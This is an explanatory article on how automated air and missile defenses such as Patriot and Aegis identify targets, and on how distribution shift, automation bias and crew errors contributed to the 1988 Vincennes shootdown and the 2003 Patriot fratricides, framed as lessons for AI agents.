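# Distribution shift in deployed automated defense systems and lessons for AI agents

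## How does an automated defense decide what it is looking at, and what is distribution shift?

In automated air and missile defenses, computers do most of the work of finding an approaching object, judging whether it is a threat, and aiming a missile or gun at it. The United States fielded the best-known of these systems in the early 1980s, when anti-ship missiles and fast jets had cut the time for a decision to minutes and sometimes seconds. Several times, these systems and their crews have fired at something that was not a threat (a false engagement) or hit their own side (fratricide). The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and another American cruiser shot down a U.S. Navy fighter over the Red Sea in 2024.

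One explanation for such accidents is distribution shift, a term from statistics and machine learning for a difference between the mix of situations used to design or test a system and the mix it meets in use. Good test results may then be a poor guide to how the system will perform. Researchers now worry about the same problem in AI agents, which are trained on data and act through software tools over many steps. Whether the term fits a weapon from the 1980s depends on what the weapon's computers compute, and much of that is public.

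### From a radar echo to a launch

The fullest public description is of Patriot, the truck-mounted missile system the U.S. Army uses to protect bases and troops. The Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine steps, from searching for targets to assessing the kill, and leaves out the classified numbers. The software has changed a great deal since then, but a later Army manual chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*, describes the same basic sequence.

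A battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control shelter on a truck, where one operator starts and monitors engagements and another makes sure that nobody engages friendly aircraft. A computer steers the radar beam electronically across an assigned sector, without turning the antenna. The crew sets the beam's lower limit after mapping the terrain, but may skip the mapping if combat is imminent. When further looks confirm an echo, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of one detected object's position, speed, height and, later, identity label.

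The battery then reports the track to its battalion, which also collects reports from up to five other batteries, neighboring battalions and the brigade above. In a step called correlation, the battalion's software tests whether the new track and one already on file are the same object. If they match, the battery receives the identity and history already attached to that object. Otherwise, the battalion opens a new file. If a crew aligns its radar slightly wrong, the radar reports every aircraft slightly out of place, so one aircraft can appear as two tracks, or two aircraft as one. The software periodically rechecks its matches and merges or splits tracks as needed. A wrong match can do more damage than a wrong position because it can give one aircraft the identity of another.

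Classification means assigning the track to a type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile, based mostly on its speed, height and flight path. A ballistic missile comes down steeply from a great height at several times the speed of sound. An airliner climbs gently and then cruises. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, flying fast and more or less straight at the radar. These descriptions of typical behavior overlap, since a jet descending toward a radar can for a while match that of a missile aimed at it.

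Identification is the separate step of deciding whose object it is. Patriot does this with a points system, according to the 1987 manual. The crew or the battalion enters criteria beforehand: safe-passage corridors for friendly aircraft, prohibited and restricted zones, areas from which friends or enemies are likely to come, a speed criterion, whether the object is jamming, whether it has appeared suddenly, and how it answers a radio challenge. Each friendly sign adds points and each hostile sign subtracts them. Every few seconds the computer totals the points and assigns a label, ranging from friend, through assumed friend and unknown, to hostile. Nobody can change individual point values in the field, but there are three sets of them, for peacetime, rising tension and war.

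Some of those criteria use physical evidence about the aircraft, which American doctrine calls positive identification. Others depend only on whether its pilot is following the airspace rules, which is called procedural identification. A friendly pilot who strays out of the corridor loses points without having done anything hostile. The U.S. Army still preferred automatic identification to manual identification, reasoning that it was faster and more consistent and left operators free to handle unusual cases.

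### The radio challenge

The radio challenge just mentioned is called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator working with the radar transmits a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should send back the right reply. *Small/Micro Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponder Survey* (Armistead, 2018) describes the several IFF modes as follows.

| Mode | Users | What the reply contains |
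|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A two-digit mission code |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for the unit |
| 3/A | Military and civil | A four-digit code that air traffic control assigns |
| C | Civil | Pressure altitude, usually together with Mode 3/A |
| 4 | Military | Three pulses, with a delay that depends on the encrypted challenge |
| 5 | Military | An encrypted version of Mode S, with satellite-based position |
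| S | Civil | Several message formats, with a fixed address for each aircraft |

Only Modes 4 and 5 use encryption, so only they are hard for an enemy to imitate. Patriot's 1987 software changed a track's label to "true friend" after a valid Mode 4 reply, regardless of its points total and even if an operator had earlier chosen a different label. A Mode 3 reply carried less weight. If an aircraft answered in Mode 3 after the computer had labeled it hostile or unknown, an officer might have to change the label by hand.

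A correct encrypted reply is close to proof that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves very little, because the aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner with no military transponder, or a friend whose equipment has failed or holds the wrong code. The military knew this. The ALSA Center, which drafts common procedures for the four American services, still called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friends in its December 2002 *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)*. But it advised commanders to prepare for conditions in which Mode 4 did not work normally, with measures such as changing the identification criteria and the rules for firing.

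Mode 5 is the replacement. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 review by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes two of its features. A random delay keeps replies from neighboring aircraft from overlapping, and a friendly transponder should answer a last challenge, sent just before a weapon is released, even in standby. In a large joint test in 2013, both Patriot and Aegis, the Navy's main ship defense, still fell short in using that last challenge.

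### Permission to fire

Whether Patriot may fire automatically at a track depends on the track's identity label and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set when a crew may fire. Patriot's computer receives these rules as a switch with three positions. Under "weapons free", the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", the default, it may automatically engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing automatically, though an operator can still fire at a hostile track by hand. The crew can also apply different settings to different parts of the sky, for example a hold zone around the place where friendly aircraft refuel.

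The computer checks whether each track that passes this filter threatens anything on a list of places to defend. It ranks the tracks and updates the ranking every second. It also predicts where a missile launched now would meet each target, and how many seconds remain before it is too late to launch.

The next step depends on the firing mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends the order in which to engage targets but fires at each one only if an operator presses a button. In automatic mode, the computer works down the list itself and fires unless the operator, who is watching, intervenes. The crew can add a delay for review, which the 1987 software let them set from 0 to 30 seconds. An operator can also pick targets manually at any time.

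Semi-automatic mode gives a human only partial control. Patriot has separate settings for identification and for firing, so a crew can fire by hand at a track that the computer has labeled. The person firing is then judging a symbol on a screen that is already marked "hostile". Relying on that label more than its reliability warrants is called automation bias, and firing by hand does not prevent it.

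### Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot

Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. According to Watermolen's *The shield of the fleet* (2025), the Navy's earlier ship-launched missiles, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, had been developed separately and worked poorly together, while the Soviet Union was building more and better anti-ship missiles. Aegis combined radar, computers and weapons in one system. The Navy first deployed it in 1983, aboard USS Ticonderoga, ten years after installing a development model of the radar on a test ship. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar detects and tracks automatically and can follow more than 100 objects at once. Software merges the reports of several sensors into a single track file. Ordinarily, operators choose the weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the intercept, but the system can also do much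 more of this automatically. The Navy's general specification for ship combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for manuals to describe manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. It also covers what sailors call doctrine, the rules a crew enters in advance to adjust and select the automated reactions, which means that people make some of the decisions hours before there is a target.

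Phalanx is much simpler and makes more decisions on its own. It is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute at whatever gets past a ship's other defenses. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. Its original targets were anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft at short range, and a 1999 version added small boats, helicopters and drones. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that autonomously searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and assesses the kill. It needs no help from the ship's other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), though a sailor can override it. In manual mode, the gun's computer still picks out the threat and recommends firing, but the operator pulls the trigger. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* reports that the gun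 beat its maintenance and reliability specifications in a 1977 operational test, but those specifications don't measure whether it picks the right target.

Patriot entered service in January 1984 as a defense against aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defense against intercontinental missiles that the Army had operated briefly in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned this from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and its computer fought the battle once someone had given permission. Patriot works lower down, in air full of clutter and of friendly and civilian traffic. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its automatic logic was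 too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first instructions were to leave the automatic mode off.

Patriot's job changed in 1988, when the Army began upgrading it to shoot at short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in each step, so the crews switched to automatic. Hawley says the Army's unwarranted trust in the automatic mode began with that war.

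### Distribution shift and its kinds

Hawley does not use the term, but the move from Safeguard to Patriot is a fair first example of distribution shift. To say exactly what shifted takes a little notation. Let x be the input, everything the system has to go on about a track: speed, height, path, IFF replies. Let y be the truth, for instance "threat" or "not a threat". The joint distribution P(x, y) says how often each combination of input and truth occurs. Distribution shift means that

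P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y),

where the left side describes design and testing and the right side describes real use. The joint distribution can be split in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y),

and the usual kinds of shift correspond to a change in one of these factors.

In input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y given x) stays the same. The system sees a different mix of tracks, but a given track still indicates the same thing. Suppose engineers test a battery with a few aircraft types over open desert, and it then goes to a coast crowded with dozens of types and with other units' radars. Many of the tracks there will be unlike any the engineers used to test its rules. In one report on Patriot, DOT&E recommended that the Army test the system in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types, sensors and weapons,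 which suggests that the office thought the tested mix was too narrow.

Base-rate shift is a change in P(y), the proportion of threats among the things the system tracks, while threats and non-threats each look the same as before. A system built for a large air war is designed for many attackers. In peacetime, or against an enemy whose air force stays on the ground, nearly everything it tracks is harmless. Patriot's three sets of points look like a manual correction for this shift, since the same behavior gets a different total in peace and in war. They may equally reflect the greater harm from missing an attacker in wartime. In either case, someone has to choose the right set from only three options.

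Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), so that the same input comes to mean something else. A track flying down the safe-passage corridor at the prescribed speed is a friend as long as only friends know where the corridor is. Once the enemy has learned the route, an identical track may be an attacker. Concept shift is easily confused with a base-rate shift, which also changes P(y given x) by Bayes' rule, because the same ambiguous track is less likely to be a threat when threats are rare. It is a base-rate shift if hostile tracks look the same as before but there are fewer of them, and concept shift if the signs used to identify them no longer mean what they did, though real cases usually involve both.

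At least two of these occurred when engineers moved Safeguard's logic into Patriot. The inputs were different, and so was the proportion of threats, since nearly everything on Safeguard's screens in a nuclear attack would have been part of the attack. The tolerance for risk also changed, although it is not part of P(x, y). As Hawley points out, it is very high in a nuclear war, but it is not over a friendly army. A system can therefore become unsuitable even if it makes mistakes at the same rate, because each mistake matters more.

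An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything that design, training or testing covered, whereas a distribution shift is a change in the whole mix of inputs. If a system's rules cover only aircraft and missiles, the first small, slow drone it tracks is an out-of-distribution input, and the distribution has shifted by the time drones make up half the traffic. A shift can also happen without any out-of-distribution inputs. In a pure base-rate shift, every track may look familiar, so checking each track for unfamiliar features would not reveal the shift.

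### Counting the mistakes

A system that sorts tracks into threats and non-threats can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a non-threat that the system treats as a threat, and it becomes a false engagement if somebody fires at it. A false negative is a real threat that the system lets pass. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If Patriot's software is set to label a track hostile after fewer negative points, it will miss fewer attackers but label more friendly tracks hostile. On a ship that a single missile could sink, it can make sense to accept many false alarms, provided that something other than the alarm decides whether to shoot.

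Precision is the share of a system's alarms or engagements that concern real threats:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives).

If a system raises ten alarms and eight of them are real missiles, its precision is 0.8. If it also missed four missiles, it caught eight out of twelve, so its recall is about two thirds. Missed missiles don't affect precision. Precision matters more than recall to a friendly pilot, and it falls as real threats become rarer, even if the radar, software and crew stay the same. Precision measured on a test range full of mock attackers therefore can't be assumed to hold where real threats are rare.

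### What counts as "testing" when nobody trained the system

All of this vocabulary developed around systems that learn from examples. For those systems, the left side of the inequality corresponds to the data that engineers used for training and testing. ARI, an American AI policy group, gave an example in 2026: a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly on pictures of Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. ARI stresses in the same paper that Aegis and Patriot do not learn from examples. Their programmers wrote explicit if-then rules, and after an accident investigators can in principle trace why a given input produced a given output.

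So there is no training set to compare with the battlefield. For now, the design conditions have to take its place. These are the targets, surroundings, traffic and manner of use that engineers built and tested the system for. It is open to dispute whether calling a departure from them "distribution shift" explains anything or merely renames human error and poor organization. Design conditions are also harder to pin down than a data set. Nobody can draw a sample from them, and they have to be pieced together from manuals, specifications and test reports, some of which describe conditions that existed only in computer simulations. DOT&E, for example, asked the Army to fly a Patriot test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate its models and simulations of that threat.

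## Why did the USS Vincennes take an airliner for a fighter in 1988?

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the U.S. Navy was there to escort tankers. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were shooting at an F-14, an American-made fighter that Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution.

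Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is unusually detailed because Aegis had recorded what its radar detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed. Fogarty's team could compare those recordings with the crew's memories of what they saw and said, which differed from the recordings on the two points that mattered most.

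### Seven minutes

At 06:43 Greenwich Mean Time, the Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had earlier shot at the Vincennes's helicopter. Four minutes later the airliner took off, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The table shows the airliner's flight as Aegis recorded it. Distances here and below are in nautical miles.

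| Time | Range from ship (miles) | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | – | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | An operator announces an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | The ship asks to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | The captain holds fire |
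| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | 382 | Reports of a descent reach the captain |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | 380 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | It hits the airliner |

Captain Will Rogers was focused on the gunboats for most of this time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center. Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. At 06:51 an officer jumped up and told him it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The task force commander had given him permission to fire, but Rogers held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark because his ship had not detected any radar signals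 from it.

By the time the captain turned the firing key, his crew had told him that an approaching F-14 was ignoring warnings, had left the airliners' usual route, and was speeding up and descending. The aircraft was approaching, and nobody had answered the warnings, but it was climbing. Its recorded course had stayed between 202 and 211 degrees, and it gained only 14 knots in the last six miles before the Vincennes fired. Its transponder had sent the same Mode 3 code, 6760, since before takeoff.

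### A military reply from another aircraft

The F-14 label came mainly from a single IFF reading. The ship's identification supervisor had a separate readout called the remote control indicator for IFF replies. When he selected a track, the indicator set a range gate, a band of distances from which it would accept replies. The gate did not move with the aircraft, so the supervisor had to reset it by hand as the aircraft flew on.

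The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner moved toward the ship, but the gate, the area from which the indicator showed replies, stayed over the airport, so a reply from an aircraft parked there could appear to come from the airliner. A signal from the ground that far away might not normally have reached the ship, but that morning a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply that the supervisor read, code 1100 in the military Mode 2. American intelligence had linked that code to Iran's F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14 over an internal voice circuit.

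Aegis never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner's track. Its main IFF system matched replies with tracks, which the supervisor's indicator did not always do. Another console operator, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a Mode 3 reply. This civil code did little to clear the aircraft, and carried much less weight than a military code, because American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use civil codes too.

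The ground-aircraft explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for everything the crew reported. One air controller remembered seeing code 1100 on his ordinary console, although the recorded data contain no such reply. Several men thought they had heard "F-14" from the ship's signals intelligence room, whose operator denied saying it. The two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the reading mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that from then on the air-defense team was convinced. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the aircraft would have been "assumed hostile" even without the reading, and that the crew would probably have acted the same way.

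### Why the crew reported a descent

According to Fogarty, the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. The investigation concluded that Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

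Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they arrived after the hearings had closed. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking and ignoring warnings, and an attacking F-14 would be expected to dive. This explains the direction of his error, but it would explain almost any error in that direction, and the recordings cannot confirm it. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached their view independently or had heard it from him, since he was reportedly yelling by the end.

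Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which others took for the height, or may have mixed up the two numbers on his display. According to Crist's review, the coordinator was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which fits this explanation well because it is exactly the rate anyone would get by mistaking miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator also recalled a height of 10,000 feet at a range of 10 miles. But others remembered about 7,800 feet at around the same time, which this mix-up would not produce.

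In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) proposed a rival explanation based partly on interviews with Rogers. Ships working together share tracks over a radio data link, and they all use the same four-digit number for each track. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides had also detected it and reported it as 4131. Aegis recognized that both tracks were the same aircraft and switched to 4131 without alerting the operators. That freed 4474, which an American destroyer then gave to an A-6, a Navy attack plane over the Gulf of Oman. A British ship that had just joined the Vincennes's link relayed the A-6's track over it. According to Rogers, he asked what 4474 was doing when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Somebody typed in the old number and read him the A-6's data, which showed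 a fast aircraft descending from 12,000 feet.

The recordings support part of this. At 06:52 an operator selected track 4474, the airliner's old number, for five seconds. The aircraft then using that number was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots, but two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450. Fogarty had found that no tracks were mixed up on the link, because the airliner's new number, 4131, never belonged to two aircraft at once. He did not address the possibility that someone had looked up the old number.

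The timing fits the swapped-number explanation less well. Track 4474 disappeared from the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after that operator selected it, by 06:53:44 at the latest, and the coordinator reported a descent after that. The coordinator also remembered noticing the change to 4131 while the aircraft was more than 30 miles away. Anyone who looked up the A-6 would also have been shown its range, 110 miles. The swapped number could more easily account for an earlier report, since one operator recalled announcing a loss of height when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away.

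Dotterway also compared 18 altitudes that crew members remembered with the recorded ones. Those close to the record rose over time, while those far from it mostly fell. She took this as a sign that the crew had been looking at two aircraft. But the inaccurate altitudes would also have fallen if crew members had misremembered, or had heard the coordinator and believed him. Some may even have remembered the altitude of the falling wreckage. Fogarty noted that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

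*The Vincennes incident*, a later article by Dotterway and Roberts, who had supervised the thesis, presents the swapped number as one possible explanation. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), who directs the Navy's history office, presented the wrong track number as established fact, but the evidence is not that strong. The track-number and stress explanations are compatible, since a wrong answer about 4474 could have started a belief that stress then sustained. The matter may be impossible to settle, because Fogarty's list of taped channels does not include the internal circuit that carried the coordinator's reports.

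Whatever started the error, several people could have caught it. Rogers had reorganized his air-defense team for the Gulf and put an officer he trusted in a new position beside him, with the call sign Golf Whiskey. An inexperienced officer was left in the usual coordinator's post, which removed a second check. Golf Whiskey also had to handle a busy radio circuit. The correct height was on the console in front of him, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," he told the investigators, explaining that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because he trusted his colleagues over the computer's correct data. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

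Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

### A ship built for the open ocean

Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed primarily for the open ocean. There, an Aegis ship's long-range radar gives the crew time to watch an approaching aircraft and look for more evidence. The airliner first appeared at Bandar Abbas, 47 miles from the ship, and was within missile range a few minutes later. The radar operators also could not tell an Airbus from a much smaller fighter, because their equipment did not show a target's size.

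The traffic was also different. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, with more than 1,000 flights a week. An aircraft's presence inside a corridor was therefore weak evidence of whether it was civilian or hostile. The Vincennes's screen showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, and Rogers believed that airliners kept to the middle. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, but it looked suspicious to him because it was a little over three miles from the centerline.

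The shift from ocean to Gulf changed both the inputs and the base rate, but it is not clear that the crew should have expected an airliner. Fogarty lists ten scheduled civilian departures from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, some of them apparently legs of the same flight, while F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. On those figures, a departure was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. But the airliner took off at 06:47, and on three of the previous four days the F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00. Iranian fighters had also flown during a battle with American ships in April, and the crew had been warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. A fighter was therefore more likely than usual during a gunfight, but no one had worked out how much more likely.

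Two standing instructions also made it harder for an airliner to look harmless. One required crews to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The label depended only on where an aircraft had taken off, so an airliner got the same one as a fighter. Crist ordered a correction to this guidance afterward. The other instruction was a warning that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that would seem to behave normally until the last moment. In effect, commanders were planning for concept shift, because they expected that ordinary behavior might no longer mean ordinary traffic. If crews take such a warning literally, an innocent pilot can do hardly anything to reassure them.

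The pilot could have identified his plane as an airliner by answering the ships' radio warnings, but he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and probably wasn't listening to the civilian distress frequency. The ships also broadcast warnings on the military distress frequency, but some of these were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would not have taken to mean him. Each American ship had only one radio for the civilian band, and retuning it could take an hour or more. The task force had first sent its ships an airline timetable on June 28, five days before the shootdown. Decision-makers on the Vincennes reviewed it regularly, but Cox writes that a sailor who checked it found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight left late.

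Before the ship arrived, its exercises had included missile attacks, small boats and simulated terrorist aircraft. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include drones flying like airliners.

### The reading aboard USS Sides

The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft and heard the cruiser call it an F-14. Two of its operators thought it was one of the regular passenger flights. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat. According to Fogarty, Carlson considered the absence of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, what he had seen on earlier occasions, and the aircraft's course, which would not bring it close to his ship.

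Cox adds that Carlson had the Sides aim its missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction. A fighter carries a receiver that warns the pilot of such radar and will probably turn away, whereas an airliner usually has no such receiver. The aircraft flew on, and Cox says Carlson concluded it was an airliner. *USS Vincennes Case Study*, an account critical of Rogers, says Carlson put the evidence together only after the missiles had hit, so he may have been less certain at the time. In either case, his problem was easier than Rogers's, because the aircraft was not flying toward his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

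Carlson did not pass on his doubts because, Cox writes, he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. The task force commander was on a ship in Bahrain with no live data to check the report against, and he approved the engagement partly because he too had confidence in Aegis. Automation bias may therefore have contributed to the shootdown by influencing people who could not see the Aegis displays.

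### "Performed as designed"

Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types, which remained a matter of human judgment. Fogarty called its performance excellent. These assessments are well supported for the radar and computers, because the recorded track was accurate from takeoff to impact. The software also had not pushed the crew toward firing. Its rule for automatically labeling fast aircraft as enemies applied only above 1,150 knots, and no target set off the ship's automatic alerts during the engagement.

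The displays were also part of the system's design. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four screens, each 42 inches square, which showed every track's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. To find the altitude, an officer had to select the track and read a number on a small display at his console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember the previous number. Rogers did not usually read that display himself because he thought his operators were better trained to do so.

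Both of the crew's identification errors involved equipment that had worked as designed but that the investigators wanted to change. Fogarty recommended showing aircraft altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to say "ascending" or "descending". After visiting a mock-up of the control room with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, he also suggested that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

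### Disputes over the official account

The Pentagon at first said that the airliner was as much as five miles outside its corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, a spokesman soon weakened this claim, saying only that the plane had been at least four and a half miles from the centerline. Fogarty gave a lower figure, which put the aircraft inside the corridor.

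The ship's position caused a longer dispute. The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gunfight, but Crowe told reporters it had been in international waters, as its crew had said in radio warnings. The US Department of Defense removed the ship's entry into Iranian waters from the version of the report it first released, and Crowe later admitted his statement had been wrong. Cox also doubts that the Iranian boats had been attacking anyone when the Vincennes went after them, and thinks the shots near the ship's helicopter were probably a warning.

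Fogarty found no negligence by any American and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Crowe held Iran principally responsible. Crist had censured one officer, whom the published report does not name, but Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit. Some other Navy captains thought his own aggressiveness had put him in the position of having to decide whether to fire. Iran still maintains that he shot the airliner down deliberately.

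## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the errors began when Patriot's computers labeled friendly jets as enemy missiles, whereas the Vincennes crew had misjudged an airliner that their computer tracked correctly. On March 22, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. On April 2, another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

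According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, the Patriot batteries were in this war to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Each crew thought it was firing at one of these two kinds of missile. Less evidence is public than for the Vincennes. Britain published a six-page summary of its inquiry, and U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, released short summaries of its own, but the American boards' full reports are secret.

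### A jet that fit the description of a missile

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. It had just begun to descend and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. The crew got no reply to an IFF challenge and fired. This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

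Patriot recognizes missiles by their flight path and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started descending toward its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are reasonable for a weapon the Army might send anywhere, because narrow ones could miss an unfamiliar missile. But Iraq presumably lacked many of the missiles the criteria covered, while friendly jets were constantly flying back to their bases.

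*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, places the IFF challenge after the computer's classification. The crew may therefore have taken the Tornado's failure to reply as independent confirmation that it was a missile. But the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile, so a single failed transponder could count against the Tornado twice.

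The board never established for certain why the transponder was silent. Ground staff had checked its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered a single challenge during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning, and it ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the unit off.

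The battery also had no working fallback because it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board listed this as a contributing factor, but it may have made no difference that night, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, which may be why they had trouble getting the codes. Without a data link, they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had this picture.

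The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile, and the crew followed them. The board judged the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Training did not make up for this weakness, because instructors had taught crews to react quickly and recognize generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's missiles or to false alarms. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced, while the Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained. Both descriptions may be accurate if the training didn't cover the situation the crew faced.

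The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. Those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions or the range of their missiles. A separate procedure existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed the broken transponder as one of eight contributing factors. The transponder failure explains why this aircraft was shot down and its partner was not. The British account explains more, because some transponders were bound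 to fail in a force that flew tens of thousands of missions, and the other factors are needed to explain why one failure was enough to cause a shootdown.

### One minute or ten seconds

The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how well the system's design and training suited its operators. Neither explains when the decision time began or ended.

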